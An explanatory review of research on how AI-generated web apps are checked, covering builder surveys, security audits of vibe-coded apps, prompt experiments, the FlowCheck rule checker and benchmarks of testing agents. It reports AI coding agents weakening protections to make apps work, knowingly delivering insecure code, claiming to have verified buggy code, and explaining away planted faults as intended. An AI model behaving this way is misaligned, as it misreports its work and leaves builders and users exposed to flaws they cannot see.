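Jason Lemkin noticed the deletion because his data was gone. Many faults in an app that strangers use are harder to notice, because everything still works for the person who built it. Many people may now be in this position. The app-building platform Lovable reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new apps a day in early 2026 (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*). Replit's chief executive has claimed that 75% of its users never write a line of code.

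### How builders say they check

Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 people who vibe code, recruited online in early 2026. The sample included 54 non-programmers, 54 novices who had taken courses or done small projects, and 54 professionals. ChatGPT was the most common tool in all three groups. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives the median ratings for six of them.

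| Statement, in short | Non-programmers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code looks right but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I trust the code even when I don't fully understand it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| After an error, I ask the AI again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
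| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only the last two rows differ significantly between groups. Non-programmers asked again more than professionals did, and gave up in confusion more than either of the other groups. The groups also differed in how often they checked code before using it. About 45% of professionals said they always did, and the only people who said they never did were non-programmers.

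The typical participant in every group agreed both that they test carefully and that they usually run the code once to see if it works. These answers are hard to reconcile unless participants count that one run as careful testing. A professional might also take "carefully" to mean reading every line, while a non-programmer might take it to mean clicking every button, so equal ratings don't show that the groups check their code equally thoroughly.

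Public accounts of vibe coding suggest less careful checking than the survey, in which the typical participant denied running code unchecked. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) collected 518 accounts of what people did from 101 blog posts, articles and forum threads, and found that many people skipped testing or handed it back to the AI. People may present themselves as more careful in a survey, or they may write blog posts about their more reckless projects.

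Skipping checks can also be sensible. The interviewees and online commenters in *Good Vibrations?* (2025) chose which projects to vibe code based on the risk. In the survey, 65% of non-programmers vibe coded for hobbies and 28% for work. But 31% of non-programmers had made web or mobile apps, about the same share as novices and close to the 37% of professionals.

### What lies behind the group differences

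Fawzy and colleagues then tested whether the groups still differed after accounting for how many hours a week people vibe coded, how long they had been doing it, and how many hours a week they coded without it. They used ordinal logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a higher answer on an ordered scale.

With these habits in the model, none of the group differences was significant. Professionals and non-programmers had almost identical odds of asking again instead of debugging (odds ratio 1.01). People who did more coding without AI asked again less often and checked more often. Each step up the scale of hours multiplied the odds of more frequent checking by 1.15, so five steps would double them.

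This doesn't mean that non-programmers check as much as professionals. The model compares professionals with non-programmers who code without AI equally often, and there can't be many of those. About 46% of the non-programmers never coded without AI, while roughly half of the professionals did so for at least 11 hours a week. This kind of coding is a large part of what makes someone a professional, so holding it constant removes much of the difference between the groups.

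The result suggests that practice matters more than job title, and that a non-programmer who began to write some code might also begin to check more. But a survey taken at one time can't show that practice causes checking, since cautious people may do more of both. The estimates are also imprecise. The odds ratio for checking among professionals was 1.40 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 2.34), so a large difference could remain. No factor in the model was significant for giving up in confusion, so the model doesn't explain one of the survey's clearest contrasts.

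Fawzy and colleagues interpret the pattern as a possible "perception–action gap", in which people at every level know that AI-written code can be faulty, but their ability to do something about it depends on experience. They present this as a hypothesis because they asked people what they did rather than watching them. They also point out that the groups may hold similar opinions because they have all heard the same warnings, and that asking the AI again may be an efficient way to work. The statements were also general, so someone could agree that AI-written code is "fragile" without knowing what could go wrong with a login page.

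Some evidence suggests that programming knowledge helps people build apps with AI even when they can't see the code. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) had 100 students build small web apps by writing prompts to an AI agent and trying out the results. A human grader scored the finished apps. The scores rose with the students' results on a computer science test (correlation 0.39) and, less strongly, with their writing skill (0.29). The computer science results account for about 15% of the variation in app scores. The study did not measure whether the students knew what was wrong with their apps.

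### An open database behind working screens

Suppose the wholesaler's manager asks for a website where customers log in and see their own orders. In many such apps, the page in the customer's browser sends requests straight to a database on the internet. When a customer called Baker opens "My orders", the page requests the orders where the customer is Baker.

That filter is part of the page, and someone with a little technical knowledge can send the same request without it. The database therefore needs its own rule that each customer may read only their own rows, which is known as row-level security. If the agent leaves the rule out, this is what happens:

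| Action | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Baker logs in and opens "My orders" | Baker's orders appear | Baker's orders appear |
| Baker places a new order | The order is added to the list | The order is added to the list |
| Someone types a wrong password | The site refuses | The site refuses |
| An outsider asks the database for all orders | The database returns nothing | The database returns every customer's orders |

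The manager would probably try the first three and be satisfied. Ordinary use would never reveal the problem, because the rule only affects requests that the app itself never sends.

Judging an app by whether it runs can make it less secure. If the rule is too strict, Baker sees an empty page and complains, and the manager asks the agent to fix it. If the rule is too loose, nobody complains. An agent that responds only to complaints will therefore tend to loosen such rules. Deng and colleagues audited real apps and traced 100 of 1,186 security flaws to repairs that got something working by weakening a protection. In one case, the login system was producing an error, and the repair added a second way to log in, with the username and password written into the code.

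Some flaws show up if the builder tries things that ought to fail. In another app from the audit, the login code looked up the user's email address but never checked the password. A comment in the code read, "For now, just log them in." The owner could log in normally, but so could anyone who knew the owner's email address. Typing a wrong password would have exposed this. The wholesaler's manager could also log in as one customer and try to open the web address of another customer's order. Such checks take no training, but they find only the problems that someone thinks to test for, and few non-programmers would think of writing to the database directly.

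### Two hundred public apps

Real apps have left their databases open. CVE-2025-48757, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes inadequate row-level security in the databases behind sites generated by Lovable. Outsiders could read users' data without logging in, and the entry gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Deng and colleagues also found a healthcare provider's public app that exposed a large amount of customer information because it didn't properly control who could see what. A second flaw let outsiders run commands on the app's server and take full control of it. AI had written at least 90% of the app's code, but it is unclear whether anyone had reviewed that code. It is also unclear whether anyone else had found the data first.

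The healthcare app was one of 9,041 open-source apps that Deng and colleagues collected from GitHub, a site where people share code. Traces in the files showed that the builders had used Claude Code or Lovable. The researchers kept only apps where AI had started the project, written at least 90% of the lines and made at least 90% of the recorded changes. The median app had about 8,000 lines of code and took just over eight days from first change to last.

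Of these, 984 were web apps that anyone could visit, and the researchers audited a random 200. Two AI agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, each examined every app twice with different instructions. Another agent tested whether an attacker could exploit each suspected flaw, and two of the researchers independently reviewed the remaining flaws. They counted a flaw only if both thought an attacker could exploit it.

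They found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 apps (91%), and the median among those was six. They rated about 66% of the flaws as critical or high in severity. The three most common types were:

- Broken access control, where people can reach data or functions that aren't meant for them, in 64% of apps.
- Injection, where the app treats text from a visitor as an instruction, in 54%.
- Authentication failures, where the app doesn't properly establish who a visitor is, in 51.5%.

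The news article *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* (Mawson, 2026) applies the nine-in-ten figure to all 9,000-plus apps, but the researchers audited only 200.

The builders' expertise is also unknown. People who publish their code on GitHub may be more technical than the average Lovable user, and some were probably professionals. If so, apps by non-programmers could be less secure, although non-programmers may also build simpler apps with less to attack. The audit didn't include comparable apps written by people, so it can't show that AI made these apps less secure. It does show that a working online app can have serious flaws.

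Controlled tests of agents give similar results. Mawson reports that, on a benchmark of 186 real programming tasks, 57% of the solutions from an agent using the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4 worked as intended but only 11.8% were secure. So at most about a fifth of the working solutions were secure.

### Asking for a secure app

In the audit, 55.5% of the flaws broke a security rule that the builder's request hadn't mentioned, such as the rule that passwords must be stored only in scrambled form. A non-programmer may not know these rules but can still ask for security in general.

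In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) tested how adding security requirements to prompts affects the apps an AI builds. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, built six apps, including a blog, a shop and an admin page, from prompts that didn't mention security. It then built all six again from the same prompts with a general list of security requirements added. After scans and manual tests, Andročec confirmed 51 problems in the first set, including 2 critical and 11 high-severity ones, and 24 in the second, none of them critical or high-severity.

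The secure version had fewer problems in all six pairs. If the added list made no difference, the same version would have fewer problems in all six pairs about one time in 32. However, the agent built each version only once, and one person decided which problems were real and how serious they were.

A larger follow-up supports the overall result but, unlike the earlier study, found serious problems. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.5, each build 100 apps with a paragraph on security in the prompt and 100 without it, 400 in total. The paragraph reduced the average number of scanner findings per app from about 20 to 13.5, with similar results for both agents, but high-severity findings rose from 301 to 398.

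The increase came from packages, ready-made pieces of software that an app installs. In the code the agents wrote themselves, high-severity findings fell from 103 to 54. But the agents roughly doubled the number of packages they installed directly, partly because they read the security paragraph as a list of features to build. Of 38 apps whose specifications included no user accounts, 36 got login or session packages when the prompt included the paragraph, compared with 17 when it didn't. Some of these packages brought in others with known vulnerabilities. Scanners report such vulnerabilities whether or not the app uses the affected part, so the real danger may have risen less than the number of findings.

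These figures also show that whether an app runs is a poor guide to its security. Of the 400 apps, 386 built and started successfully, yet scanners reported at least three findings in every one. Many of these were minor, and nobody confirmed that attackers could use them.

The wording of a request can matter more than its length. Deng and colleagues took 70 flaws from their audit, restored each app to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They ran each version of the experiment 210 times, three times per flaw.

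| Version | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request to GPT-5.6 Terra | 26% |
| Same request, plus "ready for production" | 11% |
| Same request, with security instructions installed in the agent | 12% |
| Same request, plus an instruction to review the changes | 24% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 46% |
| Short request to a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40% |
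| Short request to a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% |

An agent had already made each of these mistakes once, so 26% is not the rate for ordinary requests, and the comparisons are more informative. A phrase that anyone could type cut the rate by more than half, while asking the agent to check its own work, as many non-programmers do, hardly helped. The detailed request seems to have done badly because the agent followed the technical instructions literally and relied less on its own judgement about security. A non-programmer who pastes in technical advice without understanding it could therefore make the code less secure.

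In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw came back (90 of 434), the agent recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. A builder who reads the agent's messages might catch some of these. In 22% of cases, three identical attempts did not all have the same outcome, so getting a secure feature once doesn't guarantee getting it the next time.

### What security scans catch

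Some platforms now offer to check for security problems. *Vibe Coding in Practice: Flow, Technical Debt, and Guidelines for Sustainable Use* (2025) describes Lovable's "Security Scan", which uses language models to find problems and can repair them automatically. This suits people who can't read code, since they don't have to understand a problem or know how to fix it. But no one seems to have published measurements of how many flaws the scan misses or how often its repairs work.

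Andročec checked six pairs of apps by scanning the code, scanning the running app, and testing by hand. Of the 75 confirmed problems, 63 turned up in only one of these three checks, so someone who relied on a single scanner would have missed many of them.

The automated scanners also missed the most serious problem, which was in a task-management app. When a user logs in, the app issues a digital pass, signed with a secret key, that identifies the user in later requests. The agent had written the key into the code. Anyone who knew the key could make a valid pass for any user and take over the account, which Andročec confirmed by hand. The scanners' most severe alert was a false alarm, so a non-programmer who trusted them would have worried about the wrong problem.

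AI auditors can do much better when they are thorough. Deng and colleagues tested their process on Juice Shop, an app with a maintained list of known vulnerabilities, and it found 95.7% of them. For the 200 real apps, it used 2.85 billion tokens, or about 14 million per app. A scan built into an app builder may be far less extensive, and a user who reads "no issues found" can't tell from that how thorough the scan was.

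Even the thorough process raised many false alarms. After the researchers merged duplicates, the AI auditors' reports contained 2,125 possible flaws, and 44% of these failed the later checks. With automatic repair, the builder doesn't have to judge each alarm, but the repair also changes parts of the app that may have been fine. The builder would then need to try the app again, which can show whether the repair broke something but usually not whether it fixed the flaw.

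### Whether a polished app seems more correct

A clean design might make people think an app is also correct and secure. In an earlier study of charts made with ChatGPT, some people seemed to trust charts because they looked clear. For apps, the closest evidence is about trust in general.

Ortiz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt to Product*, had Replit, Bolt and Google's Firebase Studio each build apps from the same 96 prompts. After trying pairs of apps, 205 people with varied backgrounds said which one looked better and which they trusted more. Firebase won most often on both questions and Replit least often:

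| Platform | Comparisons won on visual appeal | Comparisons won on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Firebase Studio | 45.5% | 41.2% |
| Bolt | 36.8% | 29.2% |
| Replit | 28.9% | 22.7% |

This fits the idea that people trust better-looking apps more, but three platforms are too few to establish it. The platforms also ranked in the same order for ease of use, so people may have trusted some apps more because they were easier to use. But when people rated one app at a time, Firebase's apps scored slightly lower for ease of use than the others, so the results depended on how the researchers asked.

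In *Usable but Conventional*, Romero, Wiese and colleagues (2026) asked 92 people to rate interface prototypes without telling them whether a person or an AI had made each one. The ratings were good for usability but neutral or negative for originality, which suggests AI-made designs can feel easy to use without being impressive.

Neither study asked people whether the apps were correct. Nobody seems to have measured whether a polished interface makes people more likely to accept a faulty AI-built app.

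### How few experiments there are

Experiments are rare in research on vibe coding as a whole. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* reviews 266 sources published between January 2022 and September 2026, and classifies only ten (under 4%) as experiments or user studies, five of them peer-reviewed. Another 46 were experience reports or practical guides, and 24 were opinion pieces, essays or journalism. The number of experiments may be somewhat higher, because 33 other sources used mixed methods.

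The share of sources that are experiments or user studies doesn't seem to be growing. They made up seven of the 113 sources published up to October 2025 and three of the 153 published after that. The review also grades nine findings about outcomes such as productivity, quality and defects by how much evidence supports them and how consistent that evidence is. It rates the evidence as strong for none of them, moderate for three and weak for six.

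One experiment could test both the perception–action gap and the effect of polish. Researchers could give non-programmers, novices and professionals the same apps, some with known faults, and show half of each group a plain design and the other half a polished one. Participants would estimate how likely each app was to be faulty, then try to find any faults and get the AI to fix them. If Fawzy and colleagues are right, the three groups would give similar estimates, but the professionals would find and fix more faults.

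## Checking an app by pointing at what should change

A customer with $50 of goods in an online shop types the promotional code SAVE20 and clicks "Apply". The page displays "Discount applied!", but the total stays at $50. Vir and colleagues use an example like this to introduce FlowCheck, a research system that lets people state what an app should do by clicking on its visible parts. FlowCheck then checks the code against those statements.

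The function behind the button does most of its job:

1. It reads the code from the box and confirms that it is SAVE20.
2. It fetches the saved total, 50.
3. It multiplies the total by 0.8 to get 40.
4. It displays the success message.

The function never saves or displays the new total of 40, so it is lost when the function ends. The shop's builder would notice this if they looked at the total after applying a code. But they might look only at the message, and they are unlikely to retry the code after every later change to the app.

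### Twenty-three silent failures

Vir and colleagues studied what kinds of silent failure occur by having Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the app builder Lovable each make the same four apps: a scheduler for workshop speakers, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. Each app went through four stages: a first version, a new feature, a reorganisation and a change to an existing feature. They wrote down what they expected before generating anything and checked the results by hand.

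They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and from every system, and sorted them into five categories.

| Category | Example | Systems that made this mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The output doesn't match the data or action behind it | Clicking a small picture in the gallery opened a different picture | All three |
| A later change removes an earlier rule | Tasks could jump from "not started" to "finished", which an earlier request had forbidden | All three |
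| The screen offers something that doesn't work | An archive area invited users to move cards into it, but dropping a card there did nothing | Claude and DeepSeek |
| A later change breaks a working feature | Task cards stopped showing their status when the board became a whiteboard | All three |
| The app doesn't save or restore data properly | The gallery saved favourites by position, so different pictures were marked as favourites after a reload | All three |

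Four of the five example mistakes appeared in the work of all three systems, so switching between the systems would not have avoided them. In two of the categories, a later request damages a feature the builder has already seen work, so the damage is easy to miss.

FlowCheck's rules could fully express 11 of the 23 failures (48%), in which an action on the screen should or should not have had a certain effect. Others were harder to express. For example, checking whether dragging a card into an archive works may require running the app.

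### From a click to a formal rule

FlowCheck first gives an identifier to every button, box and label in the app that lacks one. It then opens the app with a panel on top, where the user completes a sentence of the form "When I take [action], these update: [component]". The user fills the gaps by clicking on the app itself. Stored data and outside services have no visible part to click, so the user picks them from a list. The user can also combine effects with "and", "or" and "not".

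For the shop, the user wants clicking "Apply" to change the total according to the promotional code. FlowCheck turns this into a rule:

```
P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1
```

Here `A(applyPromoBtn)` is the action of clicking the button, and the vertical bar means "given". `w(total, ...)` means the app writes a new value to the total, and `r(promoInput)` means this value comes from the promotional-code box. The 1 means this must happen every time, while a 0 would mean it must never happen, which is useful for rules such as "applying a code must not change the number of items in the cart".

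FlowCheck checks the rule by static analysis, which examines code without running it. An existing tool called CodeQL turns the code into a database that records the order in which instructions can run and where values come from. FlowCheck finds the function, called h, that runs when someone clicks "Apply", and translates the rule into three queries, all of which must pass.

| Query | What it asks | Result for the broken shop |
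|---|---|---|
| `path_exists(h, total)` | Does at least one path through the function change the total? | No |
| `all_paths_write(h, total)` | Does every path change it? | No |
| `source_set(h, total, {promoInput})` | Does the new total come from the promotional-code box and nothing else? | There is no new total to trace |

A path is one route through the code. This function has two paths, one for SAVE20 and one for any other code. Neither changes the total, so the rule fails, and FlowCheck reports which queries failed.

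This rule covers only the total on the screen. To make sure the discount remains after a reload, the user can add a rule that clicking "Apply" must save the total. FlowCheck then checks that the function saves the total and that the page reads the saved total when it loads.

Taken literally, the rule above would also reject the obvious repair. Suppose the agent adds the missing lines, so that SAVE20 changes the total to $40. The rule requires every path to change the total, but an invalid promotional code should leave it alone. The new total also comes from the old total, while the promotional code only decides whether the discount applies. The language allows conditions and multiple sources, so a more careful rule could probably accept the repair. But someone who can't read code might not realise that the rule was the problem, and might ask the agent to change a correct function.

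### Thirty planted faults

To evaluate FlowCheck, Vir and colleagues used Claude Code to build four apps modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack. They wrote 14 to 21 rules for each app, then guided an agent to break about half the rules. In the Twitter-like app, for example, the altered code displayed a "posted" banner even when the post was empty. FlowCheck caught all 30 planted faults and raised no false alarms.

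The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Pro to find bugs in the faulty code. They ran three prompts once on each model. The first named the well-known app and asked whether there were any bugs. The second added the features the user had requested, and the third also listed things to check, such as boundary values and different kinds of user. The best result was 26 of 30, from Claude with the third prompt, and most of the others were far lower.

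The models were good at spotting faults within a few lines of code, such as a wrong fixed value, but had more trouble with two other kinds of fault.

One kind of bug affected only some paths. In the Airbnb-like app, the total cost was updated only for bookings of up to four guests. A builder who tried the app with two guests would miss the bug, and a model could miss it too by checking only the branch that worked. FlowCheck checks every branch, so the user doesn't have to think of trying five guests.

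The other kind involved two functions that each looked fine alone. In the Amazon-like app, applying a promotional code reset a saved cart summary to 0, and the checkout later read that summary. Neither function referred to the other, so the models tended to analyze them separately and miss the connection.

Sometimes a model found a planted fault and explained it away. One found that some products lacked a limit of 99 items and labelled this "likely intentional", because a comment described the limit as specific to one product. More detailed prompts made models read the code more thoroughly, but also made them more likely to justify what they found.

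The comparison favored FlowCheck because it started with the rules that the planted faults broke, while the models had to determine both what each app should do and whether it did it. When the builder's intent isn't stated, it can be reasonable to treat a missing limit as intentional. A fairer test would give a model the same rules in ordinary language and ask whether the code follows each one.

FlowCheck's lead over the best model, Claude, is also small. FlowCheck caught every fault that Claude did and four more. If the two were equally good, all four differences would still favour the same one by chance about one time in eight. Newer models might do better, but FlowCheck would still have the advantage of always giving the same answer for the same code and rules.

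### Who would write the rules

The evaluation is good evidence that FlowCheck can reliably check rules of this kind once someone has written them. But the researchers wrote the rules themselves and then planted faults that broke them, so the evaluation didn't test whether users would think of the right rules. No end users took part, and Vir and colleagues list a study with vibe coders as future work.

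In the first study, even a user who thought of every possible rule could have fully expressed only 11 of the 23 failures. As a rough estimate, someone who thought of half the necessary rules would catch five or six, about a quarter of the total.

Clicking on parts of an app is probably easier for non-programmers than writing tests. Vir and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that non-programmers can use "if this, then that" rules. But the gallery's builder would still need to think to require that favourites stay with the same pictures after a reload.

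An AI model could suggest rules instead. The researchers tried this on the Amazon-like app, giving each model the code and a description of the rule language. Between 34% and 44% of Claude's rules were valid, compared with 41% to 65% of DeepSeek's and 45% to 100% of Gemini's. Most of the rules made sense as expectations, but many named a part of the app incorrectly or used the wrong symbol.

Writing rules still seemed to help the models find bugs. When the models wrote rules, the number of this app's seven planted faults they found rose from five to six for Claude, from three to five for DeepSeek and from three to four for Gemini. These gains are too small to be conclusive. A model that reads faulty code before writing its rules could also write a rule that treats the fault as correct, as models sometimes do with tests.

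### What FlowCheck can't check

FlowCheck traces where a value comes from but does not check what the code calculates. If the shop multiplied the total by 0.98 instead of 0.8, customers would get 2% off instead of 20%, and a rule that the total must change would not detect the error. FlowCheck also can't detect timing faults, such as two requests to a server finishing in the wrong order.

The test apps were also unusually easy to analyse, with roughly 300 to 900 lines of plain JavaScript each. Many web apps use frameworks such as React and Vue, which build the page while the app is running. FlowCheck can't fully check these apps because the parts it needs to find often aren't in the original page. This is a serious limitation for non-programmers, who may not know whether their app uses a framework.

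Finally, FlowCheck checks one version of an app at a time. Saved rules would be particularly useful for catching damage from later requests, since a computer could recheck all of them after every change. But the rules have to change when the builder changes their mind. If a scheduler first allows one speaker per slot and later allows several, the old rule will flag correct code as wrong. Vir and colleagues have not yet developed a way to update rules along with the app.

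### Agents that use the app themselves

An agent can also test an app by clicking and typing as a user would, without the builder writing any rules. This could be valuable because AI-built apps can have bugs when first built. In *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026), Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, built 102 web apps in a single pass with no repairs. Only 23 had no known bugs, and the apps averaged 1.86 bugs each.

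The studies of testing agents described here counted the bugs that agents found, but they did not test whether non-programmers catch more bugs with an agent's help.

An early example is WebProber, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ye, Yu and colleagues tested it on 120 academics' personal websites (*AI Agents for Web Testing*, 2025), where it found 29 real problems, such as links to the wrong paper. But 85% of its reports were false alarms. Many occurred because the agent's browser couldn't open some PDF files, and the agent reported this as a fault in the websites. A non-programmer could check such a report by opening the file, but might give up after several false alarms in a row.

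Newer agents find more, though they still miss a lot. In *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 95 faults in 20 web apps, based on patterns from real bug fixes. The agents could see and operate each app but had no description of what it should do. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 5.5, found 69 of the faults (73%). With simpler software than Claude Code, the same model found only 40, and the other models found between 6 and 26.

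If an agent found 73% of the bugs in apps that averaged 1.86 each, it would miss about one bug for every two apps. The real number could be quite different, because the two figures come from separate sets of apps with different bugs.

Faults were harder to find when their effects appeared only on a later screen. Claude Code found four of these eight faults, compared with 65 of the other 87. Agents also saw faults without recognising them. These examples come from the runs with simpler software:

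- A converter turned 421 into the Roman numeral CDXX, which is 420. The agent noted that it "works normally".
- A window stayed open after the user created an item. The agent assumed that this was for creating several items in a row.
- Clicking on a contact called Alex opened a chat with Taylor. The agent typed "Hello Taylor!"

Someone who wanted to write to Alex would probably notice the last fault immediately. The agent had no such goal, so it adapted to whatever appeared on the screen.

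Claude Code repaired 67 of the 69 faults it found, and its other two repairs were arguably valid too. In one of those two, it was told that a "Reserve" button did nothing, and it made the button scroll to the list of rooms. In the original app, the button opened the checkout.

### How much a description of the bug helps

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how much agents benefit from knowing what should happen in *SWEeper-Bench*. They collected 200 open-source web apps, each with a real bug that appears only after a series of actions, and asked 15 agents to find and fix problems in one area of each app. The best agent, Grok 4.6 running in Cursor, fixed the target bug without breaking nearby features in 59% of the apps.

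Five of the agents also tried the tasks with a description of the bug and the correct behaviour, and their success rates rose from 35–51.5% to about 96%.

One of the apps was Focalboard, a tool for organising projects. When someone shared a board with a colleague, the board never appeared in the colleague's sidebar. The person sharing it saw nothing wrong, and seeing the fault took nine steps and two accounts. Yao and colleagues examined four agents that all reached the colleague's empty sidebar. Two fixed the fault. Of the other two, GPT-6 Astra moved on to other bugs, and Claude Opus 5 treated the behaviour as intended because the app's existing tests didn't require the sidebar to change.

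The description that helped agents fix this fault included the requirement that the colleague see the board in their sidebar. Any user of the app could write that. Stating an expectation in ordinary language may therefore provide much of the benefit of a formal rule, at least with current models. But the researchers already knew which expectation the app violated. A builder would have to think of it among many others, as would FlowCheck's users.

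The study also supports telling the agent to test the app in a browser as a real user would. Without that instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna opened a browser in only two of the 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 in six. With it, GLM 5.3's success rate rose from 31.5% to 43.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 39.5% to 42%.

*WebTestBench* (2026) evaluates agents on a method that might suit non-programmers better. The agent turns the user's request into a checklist, then operates the app and marks each item passed or failed. A builder could read the checklist before testing starts and add anything missing. The benchmark measures agents' performance, so it doesn't show whether builders would notice what is missing.

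### Designs tried by people who don't program

In *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026), a non-developer and a developer repeatedly tested and repaired an app made with Google AI Studio, using Gemini 3.8 Flash. They worked in Romanian, and the non-developer did about 80% of the tasks. At every step, the AI system's output included a claim that it had verified its code, but the team kept finding errors.

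The team describes the finished app as free of bugs, which testing alone can't establish. The project is an encouraging example of what a persistent non-developer can do with some expert help. But it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the team's method caught more defects than ordinary trial and error.

Teachers are another promising group because they know their subject and are used to correcting other people's work. *SimStep* (Kaputa, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that helps teachers make interactive simulations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tool draws a diagram of the concepts involved before it writes any code. In the paper's example, an imaginary science teacher called Carlos is simulating a hot-air balloon and notices that the diagram links buoyant force directly to the balloon's mass, when the force should depend on the density of the surrounding air and the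 volume displaced. He corrects the diagram, and the tool writes the code from it.

SimStep can also operate the finished simulation and ask the teacher about the result. For example, it raises the temperature and asks whether the balloon behaves as Carlos intended. These questions are similar to TiCoder's questions about outputs, except that the teacher watches the simulation run.

Eleven teachers tried SimStep and gave it an average usability score of 4.66 out of 6. The study had no comparison group and didn't count the defects the teachers caught. The researchers added the guided questions after the study because participants had felt lost when correcting their simulations, so the study didn't test them.

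In *Harnessing Generative UI for Education* (2026), teachers also rated AI-made simulations as usable, with an average above 8.1. But reviewers had chosen the best of five versions for each idea before the teachers saw any. High usability ratings don't show that the teachers would have noticed a scientific mistake, either.

In *PromptDecipher*, Koyama, Xiao and Stamper (2026) address the more basic problem that people may not test at all. They examined 121 tutoring chatbots made by teachers and found that almost none of the teachers had tested theirs systematically before publishing. PromptDecipher lets a teacher talk to the chatbot as an imaginary student and rewrite any reply they don't like. An AI model then works out what the teacher wanted, proposes a change to the chatbot's instructions and repeats the earlier tests to check whether the change has broken anything. The teacher must complete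 this process before publishing.

Forcing people to test will probably make them test more, but a teacher in a hurry could approve every reply without reading it. Koyama and colleagues planned to measure the effect on testing in a course for teachers in autumn 2026, and their paper has no results on whether teachers catch more faults. The tool checks a chatbot's instructions, not the code of an app.

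Automatic checks can mislead teachers if they measure the wrong thing. *Beyond Prompt-to-App* (Kadir, Liow and colleagues, 2026) traced six attempts by three account holders to make apps with a tool for teachers. One account holder asked for a companion that would discuss the originality of students' work and encourage critical thinking. The tool classified this request as "retrieval practice" and produced a flashcard app. The app scored 95 on the tool's automatic check of packaging and security, where the minimum was 60, even though another stage had called for a manual review.

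Someone who opened the app would probably notice the flashcards, whatever the score. The researchers didn't run the apps or interview the teachers, so it is unclear whether anyone was misled.

The error messages might have been less helpful. One account holder tried four times to make a science revision app, submitting each of two versions of the request twice, and never got a usable app. The messages used terms from the tool's internal templates, "reflection journal" or "artifact review", and didn't explain what to change in the request. Kadir and colleagues suggest showing teachers each of their requirements next to the corresponding part of the plan and the app, marked as kept, changed or missing. They have not built or tested this, but with it the teacher would have seen "discuss originality" next to "flashcards" before opening the app.
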